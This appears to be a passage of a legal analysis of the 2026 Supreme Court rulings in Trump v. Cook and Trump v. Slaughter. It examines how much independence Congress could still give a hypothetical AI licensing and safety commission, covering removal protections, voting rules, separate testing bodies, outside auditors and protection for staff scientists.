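*Trump v. Cook* (2026) concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Board, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence. Within half an hour, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" He fired her on 25 August, citing the allegation as cause. No President had tried to fire a governor before. A district judge ordered that she stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

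The Court refused by five votes to four. Roberts again wrote the opinion, this time with Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. He relied on the Court's 1901 rule that an official with a fixed term is entitled to notice and a hearing before removal. Congress therefore gave Federal Reserve governors this right when it combined a fixed term with removal "for cause". Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and a social media post demanding her resignation was not enough. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true, and Trump may try again to remove her after giving her a chance to answer it.

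Roberts also rejected three government arguments that would have made the protection almost worthless: that courts could not review the President's finding of cause, that nearly any concern about a governor's integrity was enough, and that a judge could not keep a fired governor in office during a lawsuit. Roberts did not fully define "cause", but he required "a substantial threshold". Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. He also rejected Cook's definition, which would have excluded anything she did before taking office.

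Summaries of the case differ on whether the Court also upheld the protection itself. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, called the ruling narrow, and Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted by News From The States, said it rested on "a narrow set of procedural grounds". According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), the Court considered no constitutional challenge because the government had conceded the point. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) lists the protection's constitutionality as one of the Court's holdings.

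The opinion supports parts of both accounts. Cook kept her job because she had not received the required notice and hearing, and the government had not disputed that the protection was constitutional. But Thomas disputed it in his dissent, and Roberts answered, "We disagree." In a footnote, Roberts described the Court as "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured". Five Justices joined those words. Barrett and Alito objected in separate dissents that the Court did not need to say so much at this early stage.

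A later majority could therefore dismiss the passage as unnecessary to an interim ruling, but lower courts are unlikely to do so. Kavanaugh pointed out that Thomas was the only Justice who thought the protection was unconstitutional.

### How well does the history fit?

The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on history. Roberts upheld the Federal Reserve "with its existing enforcement authorities", and Thomas remarked that the majority had not denied that the Board exercises a great deal of executive power. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, attributed the exception to the Federal Reserve's belonging to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power. That explanation would make the two decisions easy to reconcile, but Roberts did not give it.

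Congress chartered the First Bank in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. The government owned part of the First Bank, but private stockholders chose its directors. At the Second Bank, the President appointed five of the 25 directors and stockholders chose the rest. Hamilton had argued that even a "suspicion" of political control would damage the First Bank's credit. Roberts concluded from this history that politicians should not interfere in monetary policy. He accepted that the Federal Reserve is far more powerful than the early banks, but saw no reason to keep the central bank "trapped in amber".

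Thomas thought the comparison between the early banks and the Federal Reserve failed. The early banks, he wrote, did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them in a crisis. Paul Warburg, whom Thomas called the architect of the Federal Reserve Act, had taken the German central bank as his model. The modern Board can fine banks up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules and ban individuals from the industry. Roberts replied, quoting a historian, that the early banks had served as a "watchdog" over state banks.

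The comparison with the Second Bank has another difficulty. By the Supreme Court's own description, the President could remove the five directors he appointed, so the bank was independent because private stockholders chose the other 20. Stockholders have no say in choosing the Federal Reserve's governors, whose independence depends on the for-cause protection. The early banks are good evidence that the founders wanted to keep politicians away from the currency, but they are not examples of Congress protecting presidential appointees from dismissal. In *Slaughter*, Roberts had rejected the Sinking Fund Commission as a precedent partly because the President could remove most of its members, but he was more willing to overlook such differences in *Cook*.

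In his *Cook* concurrence, Kavanaugh gave a practical reason for settling the question immediately, which was that after *Slaughter*, any doubt about the Federal Reserve could lead a President to fire several governors and could cause turmoil in the world economy. He added that central bank independence had long coexisted with Article II, and that only Congress should end it. The danger he described explains why the Court did not want to wait, but not why Article II permits the protection. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor quoted his concern about instability and argued that the economy also depends on the independence of other agencies.

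She agreed with Roberts that the founders had wanted to protect some government work from political interference, but asked why only monetary policy should qualify. She also asked how closely a modern agency must resemble the early banks, whether it must be "quasi-private", and what would happen if Congress gave it powers the early banks had lacked. Roberts partly answered the last question in his *Cook* footnote, warning that the ruling did not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", but he did not say how to tell when a power is too remote.

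Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. The other three Justices who voted for Cook would also have protected the FTC, and the other four who voted against Slaughter would have let Trump remove Cook while her lawsuit continued.

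## How much independence could Congress still give an AI commission?

Suppose that Congress created a five-member AI commission to license large training runs, write safety rules, fine developers in its own proceedings, sue them in court, investigate incidents, test models and report to Congress. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed a similar licensing system under an "independent oversight body". Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed that idea before Congress in 2023, according to Wilf-Townsend's *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026).

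After *Slaughter*, Congress can protect the commissioners from removal at will only if they do not use executive power or if some exception covers them. The Supreme Court did not fully define executive power, but Roberts wrote that an agency uses it when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. He contrasted this with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress legislate, a category from the 1976 campaign-finance case *Buckley v. Valeo*.

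| Task | Executive power? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write binding safety rules | Yes | Clear: the Court said so of the FTC's rules |
| Fine developers in-house | Yes | Clear: the Court said so of the FTC's in-house cases |
| Sue developers in court | Yes | Clear: the Court said so of the FTC's lawsuits |
| License large training runs | Almost certainly | Inference from the "executes" test |
| Investigate incidents | Depends on the purpose | Inference from *Buckley* |
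| Test models | Probably, if the law compels developers to take part | Inference from both |
| Report to Congress | Probably not | Inference from *Buckley* |

Roberts did not discuss licensing, but refusing a license would stop a private company from training a model, and that is hard to describe as anything other than carrying out a statute against the company.

Investigations are harder to classify. Roberts counted the FTC's checks on whether companies obey the law as part of its enforcement work, so an inquiry that could end in a fine would be executive. One that explained an accident and recommended legislation would fit the *Buckley* category. An investigator who can demand documents is the difficult case. Congress's own committees demand documents to inform legislation, but a body that could also choose to sue companies that refused would be using a power that *Buckley* classed as executive.

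Congress could not preserve the whole commission's independence by giving it mostly non-executive work. Roberts wrote that all that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was its observation about an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power". The hypothetical commission would not fit that description, because it would still exercise some executive power even if its staff spent nearly all their time running tests.

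### What would happen to a for-cause clause?

If Congress gave the commissioners for-cause protection anyway, a court would probably strike down that clause and leave the rest of the statute in place. In a footnote to *Slaughter*, Roberts described this as the Court's usual approach. The President would then control a commission that kept all its licensing, rulemaking and penalty powers.

The dissenters pointed to evidence that Congress would never have created the FTC without independence. Roberts replied that they could make this argument in a case about severability. The argument would be weaker for a new AI commission than for the FTC, because a Congress legislating after June 2026 would know that the commissioners' protection from removal was probably invalid.

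Congress could write into the statute that the commission's powers lapse if a court strikes down the for-cause removal clause. Severability depends largely on what Congress would have wanted, so an explicit answer should carry great weight. But a President who opposed AI regulation could then try to end the commission's powers by firing one commissioner and winning the resulting lawsuit.

### Party balance, quorums and supermajorities

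A cap of three commissioners per party would not guarantee the minority any seats. The President could fire both minority members and leave their seats empty, or look for replacements from the other party who agreed with him. Any minority members who stayed would know that the President could fire them for dissenting.

The Technology Policy Institute's *You're Fired* concluded that the 2025 FTC firings would destroy the bipartisan rationale for keeping a separate antitrust agency if courts upheld them. The law firm Weil's more cautious *Same as the Old Boss* noted that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC, but that removal protection may have given commissioners from the other party a voice.

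Voting rules could restore some of the minority's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote. If the AI commission needed four votes to act, the three members from the President's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. The statute would have to require four votes regardless of vacancies, because if it required only a share of the members in office, the President could fire the minority and the remaining three could act alone.

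These rules restrain a President who wants the commission to act, but they help one who wants it to do nothing. With a quorum of four, firing two members would stop the commission from acting until the Senate confirmed a replacement. If the statute required a license for large training runs, developers could not start new ones in the meantime. If it allowed runs unless the commission objected, they could proceed. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all, which would be a serious defect in a regulator of fast-changing technology.

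The Senate would also keep its power to reject nominees, and Congress could extend that power to inferior officers, such as the commission's head of testing. This might lead a President to choose more moderate or better-qualified people. But once the Senate had confirmed them, they would depend on the President to keep their jobs.

### The FTC's AI policy statement

The FTC has already made AI policy under these conditions. Two days after *Slaughter*, it proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies lead users to expect systems that try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly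 steers its system toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them. Mistakes caused by technical limits do not count as deception, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough.

The proposal also applies this theory to state law. Colorado's AI statute may make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. The FTC suggests that developers might respond by distorting outputs. It also suggests that obeying state law would be no defense to a deception claim, and that Section 5 may override state laws that require such distortion.

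President Trump had asked for this policy in an executive order that told the FTC to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws requiring changes to "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, approved the statement 2–0, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, observed that the statement closely tracks the administration's wider AI agenda.

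*Slaughter* did not cause the statement, since the executive order came first and both Democrats had already left. Three Republicans on a full commission could have adopted it over two dissents, but the dissenters would have had access to the commission's internal work. Under the old law, a Republican commissioner could also have refused the President's request and kept the job.

Critics thought the policy gave the FTC too much discretion. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also argued that the FTC has no power to preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that the policy's vague wording would let officials informally pressure developers. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer the free-speech objection by saying that the policy targets only misleading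 commercial statements.

### Justice Gorsuch's warning about broad mandates

The FTC could attempt all this without a new AI law because Congress had given it general authority over "deceptive" practices. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but wrote a concurrence, which no other justice joined, about the danger of such broad mandates. He shared Kagan's worry that the President would inherit powers Congress had meant for independent agencies, and he added that a President could combine those powers. A company that survived an investigation by one agency might face a hostile rule from another and an in-house case at a third.

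Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take these powers back. Congress can delegate them by a simple majority, but a President who wants to keep them can veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. He wanted courts to enforce existing limits instead. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power, and the major questions doctrine requires clear statutory authority for extraordinary regulatory powers. Courts can also reject laws that are too vague and require a judge and jury where an agency now decides cases itself.

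A law telling an AI commission to license only "safe" models would therefore let the President's appointees decide what "safe" meant, perhaps including which political views a model may express. A court might also find the wording too vague to support a major restriction on AI development. Congress could reduce both risks by specifying which training runs need a license, what tests they must pass and on what grounds the commission may refuse. Fines the commission imposed without going to court would remain open to challenge, because the Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury.

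Detailed rules would age quickly, and Congress might not update them in time. An expiry date would help with the veto problem, since the powers would end unless Congress renewed them. Gorsuch did not propose this, and no other Justice joined his opinion. He admitted that the Court has sometimes avoided enforcing the nondelegation doctrine. But his argument gives lawmakers a reason to write an AI statute assuming that a President they distrust will use it.

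### A separate body for testing and investigation

The safest way to keep for-cause protection would be to split the hypothetical commission in two. One body, with protected members, would study incidents, test models that developers volunteered and report to Congress. An agency under the President would issue licenses and penalties. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", which strongly supports the first body, although the Court did not say exactly what such an agency may do.

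The protected body could warn the public that a model was dangerous, but it could not keep the model off the market. It would also depend on developers for access. Congress could require them to cooperate, but the agency enforcing that duty would answer to the President and might choose not to act.

Congress might also place the commission in the legislative branch. A dispute over Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress, may show how much this would protect it. The White House told Perlmutter that she had lost her job. According to SCOTUSblog, the government argues that she exercises executive power, for instance by issuing regulations. The D.C. Circuit let her return to work during her lawsuit, and on 30 June 2026, a day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left that order in place, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress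 official can stay in job* (2026).

*Register of Copyrights Can Keep Job While Suit Continues, SCOTUS Says* (Hershberger, 2026) notes that the Court said its order was not a ruling on the merits. *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (Reid, 2026) reports that the district judge has since asked both sides for further arguments. An AI body that only tested and reported would have a stronger claim to independence than an official who also regulates.

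In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, argues that measuring what AI can do is a technical job, while deciding what to do about it is political. He would have accredited private companies test models and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical office in the Commerce Department. He adds that a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, names such organizations. But the center's leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, so an administration could still ignore or suppress results it disliked unless the testers could publish them.

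Wilf-Townsend also favors outside auditors but gives more attention to their conflicts of interest. He cites a study by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors underreported pollution when they were chosen and paid by the factories they audited. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI law could copy those rules. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

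### A specialized court or a Federal Reserve for AI

Congress could move disputes over AI licenses and fines to a specialized court whose judges the President could not remove at will. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may give that protection to the judges of existing specialized courts, such as the Tax Court. Even if it may, an AI court would only decide cases, while officials under the President would still write the rules and choose whom to charge. The court could protect a developer from an unfair penalty, but it could not make the government pursue a dangerous developer.

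Calling an AI tribunal a court would probably not be enough to protect its members from removal. The labor and merit boards mainly decide disputes, but the D.C. Circuit held in December 2025 that their members exercise executive power, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported. The day after it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to review the merit-board ruling. An AI court would have a better chance of keeping its independence if it were separate from the regulator, had no power to make policy and heard cases much as the Tax Court does.

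The Federal Reserve exception offers much less, because AI licensing has no history comparable to that of the early national banks. Placing the commission inside the Federal Reserve would probably not help either, because Roberts warned in *Cook* about new powers remote from monetary policy.

### Protecting the scientists

Congress may have more success protecting the people who work for the commissioners. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. Roberts did not mention this precedent in *Slaughter*. In *Slaughter's Silence*, Bednar (2026) thinks the ruling covers only principal officers, but he worries about Roberts's repeated use of "subordinates", which could include almost anyone in the executive branch.

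A district court in Virginia has since sided with the narrower reading. Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, sued after the government fired her in February 2025. Judge Michael Nachmanoff held that *Perkins* was still good law and that her protection from removal did not stop the President from doing his constitutional duty. Other courts need not follow the decision. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes it as the first on the question since *Slaughter* and predicts that the issue will reach the Supreme Court soon.

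On this reading, Congress could let the AI commission appoint a chief scientist whom it could dismiss only for cause. The President could freely fire the commissioners, so the scientist would not have the two layers of protection that the Court rejected in *Free Enterprise Fund*. The commissioners could also overrule the scientist, and Baker and colleagues defend protection for inferior officers partly because their superiors can override them. If Congress made the scientist's safety decisions final, the scientist would more closely resemble a principal officer whom the President must be able to remove.

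Ordinary employees might be safer still if the Supreme Court eventually overturned *Perkins*. Comans managed about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion, but Nachmanoff doubted she was an officer. Baker and colleagues think she probably was, because regulations let her make certain decisions about disaster funding. By the same reasoning, an engineer who tested models and advised the commission would probably be an employee, while an official whose approval developers needed before training would be an officer.

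Legal protection is less useful if employees cannot enforce it. Federal workers must usually take a dismissal to the merit board first, and the President can now remove the board's members at will. The board's two remaining members have held that they cannot hear cases from employees whom an agency can characterize as inferior officers. The administration has also moved to reclassify tens of thousands of jobs as policy positions with weaker protection. Bednar cites a recent survey in which 22.5% of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72% said they could report one without fear of reprisal. An AI agency would need employees willing to disclose test results that their superiors wanted to hide.

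### Should a President control AI oversight?

Wilf-Townsend makes the strongest AI-specific case for insulating a commission from the President. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. In June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them. Anthropic says the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Wilf-Townsend fears that a President with this much discretion could punish one developer and later reward another in return for political support. TechFreedom, a technology think tank, also supports independence for agencies generally and filed a brief in *Slaughter* on its benefits.

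Supporters of presidential control answer that someone whom voters can remove should make decisions this important. Roberts argued that when one President is responsible, people know whom to blame. Truth on the Market's *Termination Tuesday* (2025) reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, defended the 2025 firings on the ground that Trump heads the executive branch. Gorsuch added that even expert policymaking almost always involves a choice between competing values. An AI commission, for example, would have to weigh the risk of an accident against the benefits of a new model. Freedman agrees that elected and accountable institutions should decide how much safety is enough.

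The events of 2026 support Wilf-Townsend's worry about discretion, but they are weaker evidence for a protected commission. The President controlled the Defense and Commerce Departments long before *Slaughter*, and an independent AI commission would not have stopped either action unless Congress had also taken the underlying powers away from the departments. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the executive branch must keep reviewing AI for threats to national security. He wants independent experts to do the routine safety testing, so that outsiders have some evidence of their own when an official declares a model too dangerous to release.
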